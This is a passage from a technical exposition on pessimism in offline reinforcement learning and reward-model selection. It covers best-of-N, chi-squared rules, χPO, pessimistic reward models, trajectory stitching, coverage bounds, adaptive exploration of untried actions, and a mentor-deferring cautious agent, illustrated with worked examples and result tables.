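| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The rule prevented harm from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Its average was higher than that of best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours the new rule, because the table uses the best $\alpha$ for it but a fixed, very large $N$ for best-of-N.

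Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-N, although Block also worked on the 2025 paper. They note that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared rule in the 2025 paper's experiments, either in quality or in the number of draws it needed. They also question maximising expected reward, because human judgments only record which answer is better. They instead measure *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the original model, with ties counting half.

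By that measure, best-of-N with the right $N$ is optimal if the reward model usually orders pairs of typical answers correctly. The chi-squared rule can do arbitrarily worse. One relevant difference is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the chi-squared rule also depends on the gaps between them.

Too large an $N$ still leads to bad answers under the win-rate measure, so Sriraman and Block add a different penalty. When a policy gives an answer more than $M$ times its original probability, the penalty applies only to the excess. They prove that this version is also optimal when well tuned, and that its performance does not decline as $N$ grows.

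### Replacing the KL penalty in training

The chi-squared penalty came from earlier work on training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds it to DPO with a one-line change. For each judged pair, DPO compares $\ln z$ for the preferred and rejected answers, where $z=\pi/\beta$. The new method, χPO, compares $z+\ln z$ instead. Under DPO, a given increase in implied reward multiplies an answer's probability by a fixed factor, whereas under χPO it adds only a roughly fixed amount to $z$ once $z$ is large.

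With $n$ judged pairs and the right penalty strength, the regret against a policy with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a language model flexible enough to represent the solution, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If people's preferences can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the paper proves that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

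The paper gives an example of what can happen when the judged pairs leave out some answers. The original model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one excellent (worth 1) and one worthless, each have probability $1/(2n)$. Quite possibly neither appears in any judged pair, and the fitted reward model may then score the worthless answer above the excellent one. With $n=100$ and a penalty strength of 0.1, a model trained with the KL penalty produces the worthless answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 3% for one trained with χPO.

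The experiments compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline's.

| Penalty strength | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise at the standard setting in the first row. When the penalty is weak, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. This agrees with the made-up example, where the two penalties did about equally well at their best settings and very differently at other settings.

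### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the scores instead of limiting how far the policy can move. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

$$\big[V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+c\,L(r).$$

Here $V_r$ is the average score under reward model $r$, $\pi_r$ is best-of-N sampling with that same model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy that imitates the answers in the data. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human judgments. At each step, the learner draws several answers, takes the one that scores highest, and lowers its score relative to the reference answer. The $L(r)$ term penalizes changes that make $r$ predict the judgments worse, so the scores that fall are mainly high ones that the judgments don't support. The method resembles relative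 pessimism, with reward models in place of value functions.

If the network can represent the true reward, best-of-N with the adjusted model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model whose resulting policy the judgments cover. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments.

With 64 draws, PET raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates, with KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

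| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, while the pessimistic one led to the best result in the table. That was only 0.6 points better than the ordinary model with a KL penalty. The pessimistic model's advantage was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, at 98.3% against 91.8%. On that task, the experimenters could score the answers with the same model that had supplied the judgments. All the tests used small models.

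The trained policy's divergence of 114 nats matters more for this topic than the 0.6 points. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of only 3.2 nats from the original model, so the trained policy was giving answers that no feasible number of draws would have found, and another language model judged them to be good. Answers far from the data are therefore not necessarily bad. But the theorem covers only best-of-N policies, so only the test results support the trained policy.

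*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism directly to the scores. Its method detects answers unlike those on which the reward model is reliable and lowers their estimated rewards. This kind of penalty could spare some answers that a limit based on probability would suppress, because a rare answer can still resemble familiar ones. But it would also lower the scores of correct answers of an entirely new kind.

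### Correct answers that the model rarely gives

Suppose the scores and probabilities in the example with the polished nonsense stay the same, but the one-in-a-thousand answer is now the only correct one and the answers that score 0.9 are a common mistake. The chi-squared rule with $\alpha=0.05$ still returns the rare answer 1.2% of the time, and best-of-N with 1,000 draws still returns it 63% of the time.

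No rule that uses only scores and probabilities could do well in both versions. The coverage coefficient shows the same limit. A policy that always gives the rare answer has $C=1{,}000$. The squared error in the original example is 0.002, so $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is about 1.4, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2025 paper proves that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable, up to a constant, for any method, whatever penalty it uses.

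PET has no explicit limit based on probability, but it can also suppress a rare correct answer. Training lowers the answer's score if it is the highest among the sampled answers and the judgments do little to support it. If an answer is too rare to be sampled, training does not directly lower its high score, whether or not that score is deserved.

A computer program can independently verify a formal proof line by line. If it accepts only valid proofs, a high score is never an error, so there are no overestimates for pessimism to correct. If the model produces a valid proof with probability $p$, the chance of finding one in $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p=0.001$, this is 63% for 1,000 draws and 99.3% for 5,000. At the same $p$, the chi-squared rule with $\alpha=0.05$ would return a valid proof only 2.1% of the time, however many answers the developer drew.

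A question can have a definite right answer and still lack such a check. The GSM8K problems all have known solutions, but the experimenters used those solutions only to grade the results. They selected answers with the reward model alone, and with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy. Program tests are a partial check, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Even a formal proof establishes only the statement as written, and someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended question.

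Essays and treatment plans usually have no quick check of this kind. If the reward model gives its highest score to a plan that the original model would propose once in a thousand attempts, drawing another thousand answers will probably produce the same plan again, with the same score. Asking doctors to assess the plan would provide evidence beyond its score and its probability under the original model.

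## Improving on the logged behaviour while staying within the data

A pessimistic learner can do better than everyone whose decisions are in the log while using only actions that someone tried. Most people choose inconsistently, and different people choose well in different situations, so combining the good choices in a log often produces a better policy than anyone followed.

### Three kinds of new strategy

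A learned policy can differ from the logged behaviour in three ways:

- It can choose better among the recorded actions in each situation.
- It can join recorded steps into a sequence that nobody carried out from start to finish.
- It can take an action that nobody took in that situation.

A pessimistic method can choose better actions than the logged behaviour did, and can combine actions into sequences that don't appear in the log, if the log has enough records of the actions involved. It penalizes untried actions, even good ones.

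A policy can outperform everyone in the log by combining their best choices. Suppose two doctors each treat 500 young and 500 old patients. One always prescribes treatment X, which works for 80% of the young and 60% of the old. The other always prescribes Y, which works for 60% of the young and 80% of the old. Both doctors have a success rate of 70%, but a policy that gives X to the young and Y to the old would succeed 80% of the time. After subtracting a Hoeffding margin of 7.1 percentage points, which covers all four combinations of treatment and age group, the lower bound on this policy's success rate is 73%, still above the rate either doctor achieved. The LCB rule would therefore choose this policy, even though neither doctor followed it.

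### Twenty decisions in a row

New sequences can bring much larger gains. Suppose a task has 20 decisions with two options each, where the right option earns one point and the wrong one none. The log holds 1,000 *episodes*, or complete runs through the task. The old policy picked the right option half the time at every step, so it earned 10 points on average.

Each right choice appears in the log about 500 times. An episode with every choice right has a probability of one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, so the expected number of them in the log is 0.001. The best logged episode typically earns 17 points.

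If earlier decisions don't affect later points, the state only needs to record the step number. A learner that works step by step then compares the two options at each step, using about 500 records of each. The penalties for uncertainty are nearly equal, so they don't change which option ranks higher, and the learner picks the right one every time. Its policy earns 20 points, although the log almost certainly contains no episode with all the same choices.

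Reweighting whole episodes can't find this policy, because its estimated value is zero unless a logged episode matches it. Jiang and Xie note that reweighting avoids this problem only for policies very close to the old one. A policy that picks the right option 55% of the time has weights of at most $1.1^{20}$, or 6.7, so 1,000 episodes are enough to evaluate it, but it would earn only 11 points.

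In most tasks, an action also changes the next state, so the learner must work out which states are worth reaching. Suppose one logged journey goes from home to the station and then to a dead end, and another goes from an office through the same station to the airport. Q-learning gives the station a high value because of the second journey, and uses that value in the target for going from home to the station. The learned policy therefore travels from home to the airport, a route that no logged journey took. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this *stitching* and notes that most earlier offline methods, including CQL, do it implicitly through such targets.

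In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a job-scheduling learner trained on schedules that included random ones produced better schedules than the individual ones in the log. The paper's explanation is the same as in the example with 20 decisions: a random log is far more likely to contain the useful steps, scattered over many episodes, than one complete optimal schedule.

Stitching requires episodes that pass through the same state, or through states that the learner's network represents similarly. *ASTRO* (2025) points out that when a log consists of short, separate fragments, information about rewards can't pass from one to another. Its method uses a fitted model of the environment to generate steps that can connect the fragments, but these steps are only as reliable as the model.

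### What the state has to record

The step-by-step learner succeeded because the step number was the only state information it needed. In general, the state has to include everything about the past that affects later rewards, which can greatly reduce coverage.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, $C^*$. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

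$$C^*=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\beta}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The coefficient is 1 if the old policy was already the best one. It is infinite if the best policy takes some step that the old policy never could.

The next table shows how the 20-decision task changes when later steps depend on different parts of the past. The middle column gives the expected number of records of the right choice at step 20 in the state the best policy would reach.

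| What the state records besides the step | Expected records | $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 2 |
| Whether the previous decision was right | 250 | 4 |
| Whether all earlier decisions were right | 0.001 | 1,048,576 |
| Every earlier decision | 0.001 | 1,048,576 |

The coefficient rises from 2 in the first row to about a million in the last. Coverage is very poor in the third row because the old policy almost never reached the last step without a mistake. The number of states is not the main cause, since that row has at most two per step.

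In the last row, once two episodes differ at any step, they never share a state again. The log forms a branching tree, so parts of different episodes can't be stitched together, and the best path is the best logged episode, which scores about 17 points. Jiang and Xie describe reweighting as treating every log as such a tree, even when its episodes do meet again.

Recording irrelevant history in the state can therefore do a lot of harm, at least if the learner stores a separate value for each state. Leaving out relevant history is also dangerous. If a drug helps only patients who have already had another drug, a log that omits the earlier treatment shows an average effect that may be wrong for every patient. Reweighting whole episodes doesn't use states, so it still works when the state description is incomplete, provided the analyst knows the logging probabilities.

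Skilled demonstrators make this problem much smaller. If the old policy had picked the right option 95% of the time, about 36% of the episodes would contain no mistakes, and the coefficient in the last two rows would be 2.8 instead of a million.

### The guarantees for sequences

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner's regret depends on this coefficient. With $S$ states, $N$ records and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most on the order of

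$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $C^*$ compares how much discounted time the best policy spends on each state-action pair with that pair's share of the log. If $C^*$ is extremely close to 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, which is the usual rate for imitating an expert. The learner doesn't need to know $C^*$ to benefit. As with the LCB rule for a single choice, a similar guarantee holds against any other policy that the log covers.

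These bounds show what matters, but they are poor guides to how large a log has to be. For tasks with $H$ steps, Shi and colleagues prove that their most efficient method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy once the log has on the order of

$$\frac{H^4SC^*}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^5SC^*}{\varepsilon}$$

records. In the easiest version of the 20-decision task, $S=1$ and $C^*=2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula requires 6.7 million records for a regret of one point. The log has only 20,000 records, yet comparing the options at each step finds the best policy. The formula has to cover much harder problems with the same $S$, $H$ and $C^*$.

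Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a bound that uses the actual records instead of a worst-case ratio. Their method starts at the last step and works backwards. For every state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracts a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. It then picks the action with the highest result. If no estimate is off by more than its margin,

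$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. This is the sequence version of the LCB rule's guarantee that regret is at most twice the margin for the best candidate.

In the easiest version of the 20-decision task, a Hoeffding margin that covers all 40 combinations of step and option is about 0.086. This bounds regret at 3.4 points, so the learned policy earns at least 16.6, while the old policy averaged 10. If the state records every earlier decision, the margin on the best path is above 1 by the seventh step, because only about eight records still follow that path. The bound on regret then exceeds the 20 points that the best policy earns, so it no longer guarantees any minimum performance.

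Jin and colleagues use the inequality to explain how a learner can outperform the people who produced the log. If those people often took a bad action, it lowered their average, but it doesn't enter the sum because the best policy would never take it. The method also has no term that keeps the learned policy close to the old one, so it can drop a common action completely if the log covers a better alternative.

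Jin and colleagues divide regret into three parts. *Spurious correlation* is essentially the optimizer's curse. *Intrinsic uncertainty* comes from having too few records of what the best policy would do. *Optimisation error* is zero or less if the learner always picks the action with the highest estimate. Valid margins remove the harm from spurious correlation, but the intrinsic uncertainty remains. Jin and colleagues prove that every method has some problem on which its regret is at least a fixed fraction of a measure of this uncertainty.

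None of these results guarantees a good policy when the log lacks good actions. The analyst can't calculate $C^*$ or the sum of margins, because both depend on a best policy she doesn't know. But she can calculate the learned policy's pessimistic value, which is a lower bound if the margins hold, and compare it with what the old policy achieved. The proofs, like the one for CQL's lower bound, do not cover deep networks in general.

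### Offline learning against imitation

Imitating the logged actions is the simplest alternative, and it is hard to beat when the log comes from skilled people. Copying actions in their logged proportions reproduces the mistakes too. Always taking the most common action removes occasional slips, but not habitual errors. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any $C^*$ between 1 and 2, there are problems with several kinds of situation where always taking the most common action has a regret of at least $C^*-1$, even with unlimited data. At $C^*=1.1$, this is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same problems, the LCB rule's regret shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

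*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that offline learning can beat imitation even when all the data come from experts, and that offline learning from sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can beat imitating experts, especially in long tasks. In the paper's experiments with robots, mazes and Atari games, offline methods did significantly better than imitation when rewards were rare or the data noisy. Noise can help because the log then includes alternative actions. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the log has no other action to compare it with.

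The largest test used recorded human matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents on these recordings without any new play, and they report a 90% win rate against an earlier agent that had learned by imitation. Part of this large improvement may come from better networks or training instead of offline reinforcement learning. The opponent was also a program, so the result doesn't show that the new agents could beat the best players in the log.

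Some imitation methods also try to improve on the average demonstrator. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to continue a sequence of actions given a desired total reward, which the user sets high at run time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method is less reliable when success requires stitching together parts of different trajectories, because the training data contain no example of the complete sequence. The book cites experiments in which value-based methods did better on such tasks.

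More flexible imitation has narrowed the gap elsewhere. A common type of policy predicts one typical action with random variation around it. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a policy may steer straight into it. Diffusion models can represent both choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation with diffusion models, or with the faster consistency models, performs about as well as many popular offline methods. On human demonstrations with a robot hand, ordinary imitation scored 25.8, compared with 52.4 for imitation with a consistency model and 61.1 with a diffusion model. An offline method that does worse than ordinary imitation may therefore need a more flexible policy rather than a different amount of pessimism. Cheng and colleagues suspected a similar cause for their failures on robot-hand data.

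In practice, the advantage over imitation can be small. *Learning to Staff* (2026) compared methods for assigning workers in a simulated warehouse. The table shows how much each method improved throughput over a replay of the managers' logged decisions in the same simulator.

| Method | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all decisions | 1.6% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning on high-quality decisions | 2.1% |
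| Offline actor-critic | 2.4% |

The paper warns that these figures don't show better-than-human performance, because replayed decisions may no longer suit the situation once the simulator departs from what happened. The result for plain imitation supports this warning. A policy that copies the managers may average out some of their mistakes, but it has no information about which decisions were better, so its 1.6% gain could easily come from the simulator. The gain from offline learning is 0.8 percentage points larger than that from plain imitation, and only 0.3 points larger than that from imitating good decisions.

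### Situations that the log does not contain

A policy may also have to act in situations unlike any in the log, such as a warehouse with a different layout. Pessimism seems likely to make this harder, because it lowers value estimates wherever records are scarce. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue in *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) that the pattern of these penalties matters more than their size.

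Their main example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the value of any joint movement, so the task is symmetric. A log may still contain many records of a movement at one shoulder position and few at another. An ordinary uncertainty penalty then lowers the movement's estimated value by different amounts at the two positions, although the true values are equal.

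To isolate this effect, the experimenters trained networks to reproduce values they had deliberately set too low. The training data covered four shoulder positions, and the tests used new ones. One set of values was equally pessimistic at all four positions, and the other followed a pattern that broke the symmetry. The table gives average returns at the new positions, where a perfect policy scores about 1.

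| Largest understatement of any value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric pessimism | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

With symmetric penalties, the policy worked well at new positions even when some values were too low by ten times the highest possible return. With asymmetric penalties, stronger pessimism made the policy perform worse at new positions. In the last column, the asymmetric version also scored only 0.51 at the training positions, so part of the drop at new positions comes from failing to learn the original task.

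Weltevrede and colleagues prove a matching result for very wide networks. If the pessimistic values are symmetric and the best action stays far enough ahead of the others, the policy is probably optimal in the new situations, no matter how much the values are understated. They also construct cases where mild but asymmetric pessimism is certain to do worse than extreme symmetric pessimism. Both theorems assume that the policy is already optimal in the training situations.

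With a real log, where the penalties fall depends on what was recorded, so developers may have to impose the symmetry themselves. They can add rotated copies of the records or use a *consistency loss*, a training term that penalises the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. Weltevrede and colleagues tried both with implicit Q-learning, using records from a single shoulder position.

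| Source of the log | No rotation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Mediocre | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

CQL gave similar results. These experiments cover one simple task with a known symmetry, and few practical problems are as simple. Weltevrede and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mediratta and co-authors in which popular offline methods did no better than imitation in new environments.

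Knowing a symmetry changes which actions count as untried. If the log contains a movement only with the shoulder at the top of the circle, that movement is untried with the shoulder at the side. A learner that treats the two positions as equivalent can use those records for both. The physics of the arm, not the log, justifies this. If gravity pulled on the arm, the positions would no longer be equivalent, and records from the top could be badly misleading about the side.

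## Deciding about strategies that the data do not contain

Because the simulated arm was symmetric, records from one shoulder position could serve as evidence about another. Nothing known about D connects it to A, B or C in this way. A pessimistic rule therefore rejects D because evidence is missing, not because D has done badly. Whether to try D anyway depends on assumptions from outside the log and on how much good or harm a trial could do.

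### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose that D succeeds 90% of the time in one possible world and 10% of the time in another. The worlds are otherwise identical, and in both the old rule never takes D. The probability of a particular log is a product over its records:

$$P(\text{log})=\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i)\,\beta(a_i\mid x_i)\,p(r_i\mid x_i,a_i).$$

The two worlds differ only in the last factor, and only for records of D, which never occur. Each possible log therefore has the same probability in both worlds. An estimator computes its answer from the log, so its estimates for D follow the same distribution in both, however many records the old rule produces. If it always answers 0.5, it is wrong by 0.4 in either world, and any other fixed answer is wrong by more than 0.4 in one of them.

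A fitted model would also give D the same estimate in both worlds, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how D resembles the logged actions. An analyst who uses Bayes' rule and considers the two worlds equally likely before seeing the log will still consider them equally likely afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues derived a worst-case regret that shrinks as the least-tried action gains records, but their theorems assume at least one record per action. The theorems don't cover D, which never appears in the log, and even an infinitely long log of this kind would not reduce the uncertainty about it.

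The reason for D's absence can be informative. If doctors stopped using D after several patients died, the analyst should expect it to be bad. The same log could also arise because D is a new drug that nobody could have prescribed, in which case its absence is weak evidence about its quality.

### Three criteria and their verdicts

Suppose the analyst must choose once between B, whose success rate she knows, and D, whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. She could compare their worst-case values, expected values under a prior, or worst-case regrets. The table uses a uniform prior, which makes every rate for D equally likely. In the last row, smaller numbers are better.

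| Criterion | If B succeeds 63% of the time | If B succeeds 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | B (0.63 against 0) | B (0.45 against 0) |
| Expected value | B (0.63 against 0.50) | D (0.50 against 0.45) |
| Worst-case regret | B (0.37 against 0.63) | D (0.45 against 0.55) |

All three criteria choose B in the first column, but for different reasons. Worst-case value would choose B even if B succeeded only 1% of the time, because it scores D at zero, the lowest success rate consistent with the log, rather than at a predicted rate.

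Choosing by expected value depends on the prior. If the analyst expected untried actions to succeed 65% of the time on average, she would choose D in both columns. Minimizing worst-case regret requires a range of possible rates but no prior. It also means hedging if she can choose at random. In the first column, taking D with probability 0.37 limits her expected regret to 0.23 whatever the true rates are, compared with a worst case of 0.37 if she always takes B.

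These comparisons treat the choice as final. If she will face the same choice many times, she can try D and return to B if D does badly.

### Policies that can change their minds

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, built this possibility into offline learning. Their first example is a driver who has many records of a city's main roads and very few of a side street that may be quicker. A pessimistic learner always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if it meets unexpected conditions.

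Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes and the side street takes 15 if it is clear. If it is blocked, turning back makes the whole trip 40 minutes. If the side street has a 60% chance of being clear, the adaptive trip averages 25 minutes. It is faster than the main road on average whenever that chance is above 40%. A driver who cares only about the worst case would still take the main road, because 40 minutes is longer than 30.

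In the second example, a robot has to leave a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. The robot may misread a picture unlike those in its training data. A fixed policy that picks the wrong door keeps trying it, because nothing in the state has changed. Remembering which doors have failed helps in this case, while pessimism doesn't.

Formally, the log leaves a set of possible environments $M$, and $V_M(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. Strict pessimism and the Bayesian approach maximise different quantities:

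$$\max_\pi\min_M V_M(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{M\mid\text{log}}\big[V_M(\pi)\big].$$

In the second, the policy acts in an unknown environment, and its experience gradually reveals which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore generally depends on what has happened so far, and that the best fixed policy can do far worse. Instead of the whole history, the best policy needs only the current state and a weight for each possible environment, which is that environment's present probability divided by its probability when the policy started.

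In the example with two worlds, both weights start at 1. If the policy takes D once and succeeds, the probability of the good world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the weights become 1.8 and 0.2. Records from the old rule could not provide this information, however many there were.

### The two-armed bandit

Ni and colleagues tested this idea on a simple problem before applying it to simulated robots. An agent chooses between two actions 100 times. The log contains only the first action, which succeeds half the time. They fitted an ensemble of reward models, whose predictions were similar for the first action but varied widely for the second. The estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the unseen action.

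With a large enough penalty on this uncertainty, the agent took the first action every time, however good the unseen second action was. Without a penalty, the agent learned a policy that tried the second action briefly and then settled on whichever seemed better. Because of these early trials, the unpenalised agent did slightly worse than the penalised one when the second action was worse, but it did much better when the second action was better.

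A simpler rule shows why the gains and losses are so unequal. The agent takes the unseen action ten times. If the action succeeds at least six times, the agent uses it for the remaining 90 choices. Otherwise, the agent returns to the known action.

| True success rate of the unseen action | Expected successes, cautious agent | Expected successes, agent that tries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 |
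| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 |

The agent usually abandons a bad action after ten uses but keeps a good one for all 100. This depends on each failure doing little harm and being visible immediately.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues then compared their unpenalised method's scores with published scores for conservative methods on 33 datasets from simulated robots, and grouped the results by the quality and coverage of each dataset.

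| Type of log | Datasets | Datasets where it was among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It set the highest average score so far on seven datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It performed reasonably on ten of the eleven low-quality logs. Its main weakness was the narrow logs. Over six maze datasets it averaged 28.8, while the best conservative method that also used a model of the environment averaged 64.9. On the NeoRL locomotion datasets, whose logs come from more predictable policies, it averaged 64.7, while the best rival averaged 73.3.

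Ni and colleagues attribute the poor maze results to narrow logs, which make the environment hard to model, and to rare rewards, which make exploration difficult. Adding a penalty lowered the maze scores further, so a lack of caution does not seem to have caused the poor results.

Another experiment is more informative about adaptation. The experimenters trained a version of the policy that could see only the current state, not the history of the episode, so it couldn't remember whether an earlier trial had succeeded.

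| Benchmark | With full history | With current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Mazes, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference in locomotion, where the version without it did slightly better on one benchmark. Much of the method's success in locomotion must therefore come from something other than trying actions and adapting. The method also trains little on wholly unfamiliar actions, because it cuts simulated sequences short when its models disagree too much. The bandit tests more clearly what to do about D, but it is a very easy problem.

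In a later position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through use. They propose using datasets that leave out valuable actions entirely and scoring each policy over several episodes, so that what it discovers early can raise its score later. They also say that theoretical guarantees for discovering such actions remain largely an open problem.

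### What a trial is worth

An analyst can calculate whether trying D is worthwhile if she states a prior. Suppose B's success rate is known to be 0.63, and D's could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. One use of D succeeds half the time on average, so it costs 0.13 successes compared with B. If she knew D's rate $p$, she would use D only when $p$ is above 0.63. Her average gain per later use would then be

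$$\int_{0.63}^{1}(p-0.63)\,dp=\frac{0.37^2}{2}\approx 0.068.$$

A trial of 100 uses loses 13 successes on average. If the trial establishes D's success rate, the average gain makes up for that loss after about 190 later uses. With 10,000 later uses, the average net gain is about 670 successes, even though D is more likely to be worse than B than better.

A real trial of 100 uses leaves some doubt about the rate. The next table accounts for this by assuming that the analyst adopts D only if its posterior mean after the trial is above 0.63.

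| Uses of D in the trial | Average cost | Average gain per later use | Net gain with 500 later uses | Net gain with 10,000 later uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.059 | 28 | 587 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.067 | 21 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.068 | −96 | 553 |

The remaining doubt lowers the net gain from a 100-use trial only slightly, from about 670 to 660. A 10-use trial gives most of the benefit and is better when only a few hundred uses will follow.

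The result is more sensitive to the prior. Under the Beta(12, 8) prior from the earlier examples, D's expected rate is 0.60 and very high rates are unlikely. With this prior, a 100-use trial followed by 10,000 later uses gains about 250 successes. Under the tighter Beta(60, 40) prior, it gains only about 30, because an analyst who is already fairly sure that D is ordinary has little to learn from trying it.

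The calculation so far assumes that a failed trial has no lasting effect. If the trial instead has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm as bad as losing 100,000 successes, the expected loss is 1,000 successes. This exceeds the expected gain of about 670, so the analyst should refuse the trial. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be 100 successes and the trial would still be worthwhile. The log contains no evidence about this probability, because the same records could occur whether or not D is dangerous.

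In their position paper, Ni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sequences of decisions. A Bayesian policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving an uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action. They accept that some conservatism may remain necessary, and that an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse.

### The case for refusing

Irreversible harm is the best reason to refuse untried actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent whose designers can't list everything that might go wrong. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it acts. It selects the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief (here $\beta$ is a number, not the behaviour policy), then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those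 models.

The agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under them. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. It also defers to the mentor if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

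The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. The proof uses a pair of worlds much like those in the argument about D. One is the true world, and the other matches it exactly until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. The number $w_E$ is the agent's initial probability for the second world. Because the two worlds predict the same observations until $E$ happens, no evidence can lower the second world's probability relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the second world and avoids $E$.

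The designers don't need to describe $E$ or even think of it in advance, so the theorem is much more useful against unforeseen disasters than a list of forbidden actions. But the required caution can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor could help, because its evidence would raise the probability of the true world.

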